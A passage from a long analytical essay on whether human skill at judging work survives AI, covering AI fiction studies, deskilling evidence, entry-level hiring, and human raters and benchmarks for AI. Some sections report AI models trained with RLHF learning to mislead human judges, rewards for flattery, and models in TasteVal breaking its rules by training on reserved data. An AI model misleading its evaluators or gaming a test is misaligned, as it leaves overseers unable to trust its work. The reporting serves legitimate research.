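Sales and ratings show what ordinary readers choose, and Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge that critics might judge differently. The study of genre novels includes one measure that doesn't depend on sales, the share of a book made up of phrases at least five words long that appear in a handful of earlier books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. The average was 41.6 per cent for AI bestsellers, 37.2 per cent for human-only ones and 19.1 per cent for fiction that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Recycled phrasing isn't the same as bad writing, but on this measure the AI bestsellers were much closer to the human-only ones than either group was to the prize fiction. This suggests that people who bought these novels weren't looking for originality even before AI.

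In a 2025 experiment, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 expert writers, nearly all taking or holding a master's degree in creative writing from a leading American programme. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, for $75 each. Three AI models received the same instructions, which included a summary of the scene, notes on the author's style and 20 sample passages. The writers and a group of ordinary readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

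In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) one of the models on the complete works of 30 living authors. They cut each book into passages, had an AI summarise them, and trained the model to turn each summary back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the test asked for out of the training data. The median cost was $81 per author.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives the results as percentages. Each verdict is the majority view of three experts or five ordinary readers.

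| Judges | AI model | Preferred human writing | Preferred AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Given instructions only | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Ordinary readers | Given instructions only | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Experts | Fine-tuned on the author | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary readers | Fine-tuned on the author | 31.1% | 68.9% |

Majority verdicts look more decisive than the individual opinions behind them. If three independent judges each preferred the AI 58 per cent of the time, a majority of them would prefer it about 62 per cent of the time. The 2026 article appears to use the same expert judgements as the 2025 one, so it does not count as a replication. In the 2025 article, a larger group of 516 ordinary readers favoured the AI's writing in both rounds, and more strongly after fine-tuning.

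The experts were much more consistent than the ordinary readers, with kappa scores for writing quality of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22. The experts discussed the narrator's viewpoint, the imagery and needless explanation, and often cited the same line as the reason for their choice. Ordinary readers tended to praise writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences.

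### When the experts prefer the machine

The same experts clearly preferred human writing when the AI had only instructions to work from. They changed their minds after fine-tuning removed habits that had counted against the AI, such as clichés and overdecorated sentences, so they had not simply lowered their standards. For these short passages, the fine-tuned prose was more than merely adequate, since skilled judges did not rank it below the human writing. A buyer who chose it would lose nothing that these experts could see, so the first step in the argument fails here.

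The human passages, however, were imitations by writers aged 25 to 35, many of them still students. Nobody compared the AI with the celebrated authors themselves, because judges might have recognised the originals. The passages were also too short to test plot or character development. Ferstler and colleagues found that readers of much longer excerpts from translated novels still preferred human work, though the AI in that study was not fine-tuned on an author.

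Other studies from 2026 tested ordinary AI stories rather than fine-tuned imitations. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated unlabelled stories on 11 aspects of creativity and found human and AI work largely indistinguishable. The only two significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration, favoured the AI. An AI judge given the same stories was far more biased towards the AI ones. A Villanova University study tested 1,682 readers using three human stories and three AI versions of them, according to Beijing News (新京报, 2026). dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the readers could not tell which were which. With only three pairs, the result could depend heavily on which stories were chosen.

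The fine-tuned model also depended on the authors it imitated, because its standard came from books they had spent years writing. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, cites research showing that fine-tuning on literary books can make a model repeat passages word for word. Chakrabarty and Dhillon checked that their passages did not copy the originals. If no new novelists with distinctive styles appeared, a model could still imitate the old ones, but the experiment gives no reason to think it could create new styles.

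Learning the results shook the experts' confidence in their own judgement. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them. One admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over more unusual writing. Another, a teacher, expected to have to run all their students' work through AI checkers, although such software had missed nearly all of the fine-tuned passages.

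## 2023 to 2026: whether the skill to judge survives when fewer people do the work

Translators and writers judged machine translations and AI fiction most consistently, but those tests could not show whether they had learned to judge by doing the work. This matters for the fourth link in the chain, the loss of judgement. If people can learn to judge only by doing the work, a trade will run out of judges when its last practitioners retire. If they can learn in other ways, editors, critics and inspectors could preserve the skill in a much smaller trade.

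### Experts who can only talk about the work

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to practise a field, from interactional expertise, a command of the field's language that comes from long conversation with practitioners, without doing the work. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) say that scientists use interactional expertise in peer review and specialist journalists use it in their reporting.

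Collins acquired it while studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he became so immersed in their culture and language that he could essentially pass as one of them. To test such claims, he and Evans used an imitation game, in which a judge puts open-ended questions to a practitioner and to someone who has only talked with practitioners, then tries to tell which is which. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that in one experiment, people could not distinguish a colour-blind person from someone with normal sight by talking to them about colour. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, so they know what to say about a sunset or a clashing tie.

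But this is a test of conversation, and judging work takes more than that. A colour-blind person who talks convincingly about ripe tomatoes may still be unable to tell them from unripe ones. Similarly, somebody could discuss translation fluently and still miss a wrong date in a contract. Critics of the idea have argued that all deep understanding rests on practice. The colour experiment is evidence against this for conversation, but it doesn't show that someone who can talk well about work can also find its faults.

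Interactional expertise can also only partly preserve judgment as a trade disappears, because people learn it by talking to practitioners, as Collins did with working physicists. A few hundred practitioners could keep a much larger number of editors and critics well informed, but once those practitioners had gone, nobody new could learn to talk as they did.

The translation tests suggest that people need practice to spot some faults but not others. Avid readers could spot clumsy English, so wide reading may be enough to judge how a sentence sounds. It may not be enough to judge whether the sentence says the same thing as the original, since even bilingual researchers could not reliably see a small difference in accuracy that professional translators noticed.

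### Learning to spot AI text

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can learn a judging skill through exposure. The researchers collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had AI models write 150 more from the same headlines. Readers went through them in batches of 60, decided whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explained why, without being told which answers were wrong.

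Four readers who never used chatbots, or did not use them for writing, identified 57 per cent of the AI articles in the first batch. They also labelled about 52 per cent of the human articles as AI, so they did hardly better than chance, though they rated their confidence at four out of five. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing identified 93 per cent of the AI articles and mislabelled about 3 per cent of the human ones. Over all five batches, the majority verdict of these five was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The last batch included articles by a model told to avoid the signs the five had said they looked for.

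Pooling the verdicts helped a great deal. On average, each of the five was right about 91 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would get only one or two articles in 300 wrong. One of the five missed every AI article in the last batch after taking slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. The others looked for other signs, such as stilted quotations or lists of three.

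Exposure to chatbots does not fully explain the skill either. To find more readers like the best one in their first group, Russell and colleagues recruited ten people who frequently used chatbots, had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. Five of them failed a trial of five difficult articles, and another failed the full batch that followed. So only four of these ten experienced people met the standard, which the paper's title rather obscures.

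The successful readers also relied on knowing how people write. They noticed, for example, that journalists repeat the word "says" while AI tends to use variants such as "notes" and "explains". Someone who had read only AI prose would have nothing to compare it with. Recognising AI text differs from recognising worse text, since a dull but accurate article may be just what the buyer needs. Still, many of the readers' reasons for identifying text as AI-written, such as a lack of originality or too much explanation, were complaints an editor might make about any writer.

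### Colonoscopies with and without AI

People may lose a skill they already have if software spots things for them. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres where doctors began using software that points out suspicious areas during colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they still performed without it.

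These figures come from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss of this kind. It notes that the procedures weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so a different mix of patients, the season or a longer trend may have affected the results. A six-point fall in a sample of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors found less, but the study can't show that they had stopped looking as carefully.

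A Norwegian trial has since not found the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
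|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that those doctors performed neither better nor worse once the AI was removed than they had at the start. The team had expected the improvement to last.

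The trial is too small to settle the matter. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23 per cent or risen to about 31, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer after the AI was removed. The two studies also tested slightly different things. The Norwegians removed the software altogether, while the Polish doctors worked without it during a period when they routinely used it. People may pay less attention when they are used to having help than when they know they will have none.

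Training with the software may even be useful. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned with it performed better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had learned conventionally. The software can show trainees a polyp they have just missed, which a busy supervisor may not be there to do. But the study used past records from only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

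### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial, which avoids most of these problems. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

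The programmers with AI scored an average of 50 per cent in the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people most need for checking AI-written code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from doing so.

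Results within the AI group varied even more. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 users by how they had worked with the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
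| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people who sought explanations averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. This suggests that AI does little harm to learners who use it as a tutor. However, people chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener or more able.

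The trial took about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the gap might shrink if the programmers went on using Trio for a month. They were told to work as fast as possible and paid a flat $150, which gave them little reason to study. But the assistant only answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents now complete whole tasks from a single instruction, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less that way. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, sells such agents and had no commercial reason to want this result. In its summary of the trial, it argues that people will still need the skill to catch errors.

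A pilot with 20 people and the same two tasks had produced an even larger gap. In the first of the earlier pilots, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25 per cent did so despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to switch recruitment platforms and use screen recordings to make sure people complied. An employer or college that wants beginners to practise without AI will probably need to supervise them too.

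### Fewer first jobs

Beginners can learn from practice only if somebody gives them work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month to see whether young people were still getting work. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

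The job losses among beginners came mostly from employers not hiring them, rather than dismissing them. They occurred in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, young workers' employment was flat or rising in most of the data, though the pattern was less clear with more recent records of AI use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators, not proof that AI was the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and could have discouraged hiring. The team examined that explanation in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), and thought it a poor one for a fall concentrated among beginners. In the August data, allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference, and leaving out technology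 firms or computer jobs made little. The role of remote work is less clear. Allowing for it reduced the gap only slightly in the payroll data, but Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much of the link with AI.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap in young workers' employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates may be struggling for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

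Part of the decline also reverses an unusual gain early in the pandemic, when exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, 17 more than they had gained. The payroll sample also shows a bigger change than national data do. Over a comparable period to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

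Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They used résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. In the May 2026 version, junior employment at the 10,433 adopters fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms over six quarters, again mainly through slower hiring, while senior employment kept growing as before.

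Many firms whose staff use AI never advertise for such a person. The study counts them as non-adopters, which probably makes its estimate too low. Adopters are also larger and may differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring, though junior employment followed the same course in both groups from 2015 to 2022. The timing of the decline is more puzzling, because it began in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If managers expected too much of AI, the decline may be temporary.

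Both studies support the third link, in which a trade trains fewer successors, but for office work in general rather than for any one craft. Neither shows how many of the missing beginners would have become good judges of any kind of work.

### Why training may stop paying

Three recent economic models explain how AI could interrupt the transfer of skill to beginners, and they predict different symptoms. In the simplest, beginners provide cheap labour in exchange for training. A law firm, for example, can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, and so recover the cost of training before the lawyer leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the beginner can no longer offer that work in return for training.

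*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, presents a model in which AI's effect on careers and training depends on how much more a fully trained person produces than a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The critical ratio of their outputs is *e*, about 2.72. If the ratio is higher, a career is at least as profitable as before AI, and training lasts just as long. If it is lower, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can eliminate the career altogether.

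Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice who can just outperform AI produces 100 units a year and a trained expert produces 300. The ratio of expert to novice output is 3, and training survives. If AI improves so that a novice must produce 150 to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2 and training is in danger. But if the new AI also raises the expert's output to 450, the ratio returns to 3. Under this model, some trades will keep their apprentices and others will lose them, depending on whether AI raises experts' output as fast as it raises the level a novice must reach.

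Enrique Ide's model, in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that skill can decline even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because more beginners may work for less skilled experts. Suppose an expert with skill 10 employs four novices, and another with skill 6 can't afford any. Automation then lets the better expert manage with two novices. The other two go to work for the weaker expert, who can now start producing. Output rises at once and all four novices still have jobs. But novices end up as skilled as the person they learned from, so the next generation has an average skill of 8 instead of 10.

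The novices would pay to stay with the better expert, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skill. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. If automation instead saves the best experts so much time that they expand and take on more novices in total, skill spreads faster. Like Henrich's model of toolmaking, this one depends on newcomers learning from the best people available. Ide notes that direct evidence of novices moving to less skilled experts is scarce, though some press reports describe graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

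Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model knowledge that everyone shares. People who work out a problem often leave something behind for others, such as an answer on a public forum. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal, explains that AI agents can replace this effort without replenishing the shared stock of knowledge. If people cut back their own effort readily enough when AI can do the work, the stock shrinks and they have less to build on. Society can then settle at a low level of knowledge, and a more accurate AI can leave people worse off than a less accurate one.

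The result depends on how readily people cut back, which nobody has measured. The appraisal also objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. By late 2026 that assumption looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI has proved major theorems. The appraisal accepts some supporting evidence, including a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. But a question that AI answers correctly no longer needs a public answer, so part of that fall may be harmless.

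So far, the hiring figures fit Garicano and Rayo's account best, because employment of young workers fell where AI does tasks outright but mostly did not where AI assists. The figures don't rule out the other two accounts, because payroll totals can't show whether beginners have worse mentors than before or whether experienced workers have stopped sharing what they know.

### A ten-year delay

Even a drastic cut in hiring takes years to reduce the number of experienced people. Suppose a field hires 400 people a year and each stays for 30 years. It has 12,000 people, 8,000 of them with at least ten years' experience. If it permanently cuts hiring to 80 a year, it will still have 8,000 people with that much experience ten years later, because all of them were hired before the cut.

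For the first ten years, the number of experienced people doesn't change, because each year 400 of them retire and 400 people who joined before the cut reach their tenth anniversary. After that, only 80 a year reach it, so the number falls by 320 a year. The last column of the table shows what happens if 5 per cent of the experienced people also quit each year before they are due to retire.

| Years after the cut | Everyone in the field, no early exits | Ten or more years' experience, no early exits | Ten or more years' experience, with early exits |
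|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 8,800 | 8,000 | about 5,600 |
| 20 | 5,600 | 4,800 | about 2,600 |
| 30 | 2,400 | 1,600 | about 1,000 |

If nobody leaves early, the field looks healthier than it is. Experienced people make up 91 per cent of it after ten years, up from 67 per cent at the start, so a client would be more likely to get a veteran. Translation in Quebec may be at this stage, since the survey there found many veterans and almost no beginners.

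Early exits remove the delay between the cut in hiring and the fall in the number of experienced people. If 5 per cent leave early each year, the number drops to about 6,500 after five years, before the smaller intake has had any effect. If everybody with 20 or more years' experience quit in the year of the cut, it would halve to 4,000 at once. Translators are at risk of leaving together like this, because many experienced ones refuse to correct machine output and some are thinking of leaving. But in the American payroll data, experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, so the delay probably still holds there. The drop in hiring of beginners since 2023 would then start to reduce the number of people with ten years' experience in 2033.

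A smaller or shorter cut does much less damage. If intake fell by 19 per cent, to 324 a year, the field would eventually have 6,480 experienced people instead of 8,000. If hiring recovered after five years, the shortfall would never exceed 380. A field that needs only a few hundred evaluators could manage after either cut, and perhaps even with the 1,600 people left after the drastic cut, provided the right people stayed.

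The table is also based on the assumption that a year of work teaches as much as it used to. A translator who has spent ten years correcting machine translations, or a programmer who has spent ten years approving an agent's code, counts as experienced but may have had much less practice in working things out. The number of skilled judges among such workers could fall during the first ten years even if none of them left.

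Recovery is delayed too. Suppose people in the field notice the problem in year 20, when 4,800 experienced people remain, and immediately go back to taking in 400 newcomers a year. The number of experienced people still falls to 1,600 by year 30, because the people who would have replaced those leaving never joined. It does not return to 8,000 until year 50.

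## 2022 to 2026: finding and keeping people who can judge AI output

AI developers draw on the same limited supply of experienced people. They need human judges to train models on people's preferences, to grade work that has no answer key, and to check whether automatic graders can be trusted.

Training on preferences starts with a person who reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual method, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

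P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being chosen by raters, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance. The developer then adjusts the main model until it writes answers with high scores. The scores' only information about quality comes from the raters' choices, so if raters consistently overlook a kind of error, training will not discourage it.

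### From crowd workers to specialists

The best-known early example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), described a forerunner of ChatGPT and used only about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through a freelance site and a data-labelling firm. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for a separate OpenAI project, a safety filter, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

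Ordinary readers could often tell which of two answers was better when one was plainly wrong. Judging answers became harder as the models improved, much as Freitag and colleagues had found with translation in 2021, and developers turned to specialists. Mercor, a company that recruits them, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000, who earned over $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day together. At that rate, $1.5 million pays for about 17,600 hours of work, or a full day's work for 2,200 people, so most of the 30,000 must have worked only occasionally.

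Tests of AI now use people with long experience. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, required at least four years in the occupation, then screened applicants with a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Those accepted had 14 years' experience on average, and their former employers included Goldman Sachs, BBC News and the US Department of Defense. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI research skill, recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and valued their time at $119 an hour.

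This demand gives experienced people another source of income, which supports Akerlof's point that a market will pay for judgement. But the developers are buying skill that other employers paid to develop. The GDPval experts had at least four years' experience in 2025, so they all started work before ChatGPT existed and learned the job largely without it. If the hiring of beginners has fallen as far as the payroll data suggest, recruiters will notice little for years, as in the example of the field that cut its intake, and will then struggle to find experienced people because too few were trained.

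### Raters swayed by tone

Researchers found early on that style could mislead raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers mark errors in AI answers that varied in how assertive they sounded. The workers noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences. The researchers found early signs that training on such preferences made models more assertive.

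In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge the output of models trained with RLHF. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether an AI's answer to a question about a long text, or a program it had written, was correct. RLHF had made the work more convincing but no more accurate. Participants accepted wrong answers more often than they did from models without this training, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some programs passed the simple checks that participants tried but failed more thorough ones. A specialist with a whole afternoon, rather than a few minutes, would presumably have caught more errors.

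Later evidence supports the raters more than the training method. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report on more than 100,000 comparisons of AI models, found that the crowd rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that the pooled ratings would still teach a model to flatter. One possible reason is that flattery is easier to add to an answer than substance, so even a small reward encourages it. The finding about the pooled ratings is the more persuasive of the two because Prolific supplies raters and has an interest in showing that they judge well. Demographics explained only about 1 per cent of how people judged, so a more representative crowd would probably disagree about as much.

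### Tests built on professional judgement

GDPval's 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. Graders from the task's occupation read the request and its files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour. For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. If graders never ranked several models at once, those 1,980 comparisons would take one person about a working year.

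The graders judged the best model of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional 47.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI has since reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5. Taken at face value, this means that people who do the job usually consider the cheap product no worse than a professional's. However, the test left out work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to colleagues, and the graders may have recognised some models by their style.

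For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12 per cent at the launch in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say that 14 specialist data firms helped to make the 206 tasks, and argue that GDPval was wrong to pick occupations by their share of the economy. The GDPval and GDPx percentages measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of a fall in ability. Together they show that a model can match professionals on typical assignments and still fail at most of the hardest ones.

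Automatic tests can pass software changes that expert reviewers would reject. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a standard set of tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human contributors, the AI had no chance to revise its work after criticism, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025.

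The coding company Cognition built a test around the maintainers' question of whether they would merge a change into the project. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their judgement into criteria that programs and AI graders could apply. In one task, the AI had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The result looks the same today, but if the project later sends its warnings somewhere else, only the first line of a long warning will go there. An experienced maintainer looks for this kind of problem without being asked, and the written criteria let others check for it too.

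Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5 per cent, and Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. By the maintainers' standard, even the best models often fail to produce good work. The projects' own code also had flaws. In 80 per cent of tasks, the benchmark's reference answer differs from the change the project had accepted, and audits often found cases that the accepted version had overlooked. In one audit, an AI agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after people had confirmed it.

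### When experts disagree

A test that relies on one expert's opinion can count a difference of opinion as an error. GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compared financial models built by practising analysts and scored how well they matched. Even with every tolerance set at four times its standard value, a third of the pairs scored below 0.70. The paper's test therefore checks arithmetic against a single right answer but compares forecasts and valuations with the range found in 1,001 professional workbooks. This allows for unusual but defensible forecasts, but it also ties the standard to common practice, including any bad habits that analysts share.

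For TASTE, a test of judgement about AI safety research, Anthropic instead looked for cases on which researchers agree, and ended with 92 pairs of research proposals. It estimates that a researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. Filtering for agreement makes the answers more reliable, but it removes the cases in which an exceptional judge is right and most colleagues are wrong, which may be where exceptional judges are most valuable.

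### A model that outperformed the experts

TasteVal measures how well a researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results. In each of its eight tasks, a human expert or an AI model described experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent carried them out. Each had 40 hours on one powerful chip. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task, then compared how much computing time the human and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model has a multiplier of 2.

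Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, while the experts cost $9,123, mostly for about 75 hours of work at $119 an hour. On this evidence, an employer would have little reason to hire an expert to design these experiments.

The experts were still better at telling real improvements from luck, which matters a great deal for evaluation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving.

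A program scored each result on hidden data, so this test did not require anyone to recognise a good experiment, and a model that beat every expert could still get full credit. People still helped to enforce the rules. An AI auditor flagged suspected violations, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked each one. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress.

Most work has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Chance could explain the drop with so few tasks, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method. But we would expect such a drop if models depend partly on being told how well they are doing.

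### Judging work above one's own level

Experts can usually recognise work somewhat better than their own, as GDPval's graders did whenever they preferred the AI's version to a fellow professional's. The difficulty comes when both pieces are so good that the judge can hardly see the difference. Suppose a judge picks the better of two pieces with probability 0.5 + *d*. To distinguish that preference from coin-tossing at the usual 95 per cent level takes about

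*n* = (0.98 / *d*)²

comparisons. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time (*d* = 0.2) needs about 24, and one who is right 52 per cent of the time (*d* = 0.02) needs about 2,400. At an hour each and $119 an hour, the cost rises from about $2,900 to $286,000.

Spending more money helps only while *d* is positive. If judges tend to prefer the wrong answer because it is more persuasive, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, *d* is negative and extra comparisons only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Hiring more people of the same ability will not reveal the problem. The developer needs some cases where the right answer is known independently of the judges, such as a program that later failed.

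Another possibility is to help the judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about a story they could not read, while two AI models argued for different answers and quoted from the text. The people chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. The kind of persuasive ability that misled participants in Wen and colleagues' study was useful here because an equally able opponent pointed out the flaws. But each question had one correct answer, and the quotations could be verified. A judge would have much less evidence to rely on if the models were debating which of two translations is more beautiful.

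### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, software can completely take over judging whether a proof is correct. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. This works even if the proof is beyond the ability of every living mathematician.

A proof checker cannot verify that a theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose you ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition, so the proof will pass. The request should also have said that the output must contain the same items as the input. Somebody who understands sorting has to notice this omission, and in advanced mathematics, finding such a mistake can mean checking many pages of definitions.

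This helps to explain why five outside experts examined a proof that a computer had already checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released its proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The experts accepted the proof in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. A proof checker cannot assess credit, because a proof's validity does not depend on who first had the ideas.

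Five people is a small number for such an important result, so formal proof greatly reduces the need for judges where it applies. But it doesn't apply to most of the trades discussed here, such as literary translation, where nobody can specify in Lean what makes a translated novel sound right.

### AI judges of translation

An AI judge is the more general substitute, and three papers from October and November 2026 reach quite different conclusions about how good it is. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. They used two linguists' marks as the standard and compared every other judge, including the third linguist, against that standard.

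| Judge | Serious errors found | Better of two translations correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Professional linguist | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Untrained judge, seeing both translations | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Untrained judge, seeing one at a time | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| WMT contest's own annotators | 26.6% | 42.7% |
| Best AI judge | 82.0% | 69.3% |

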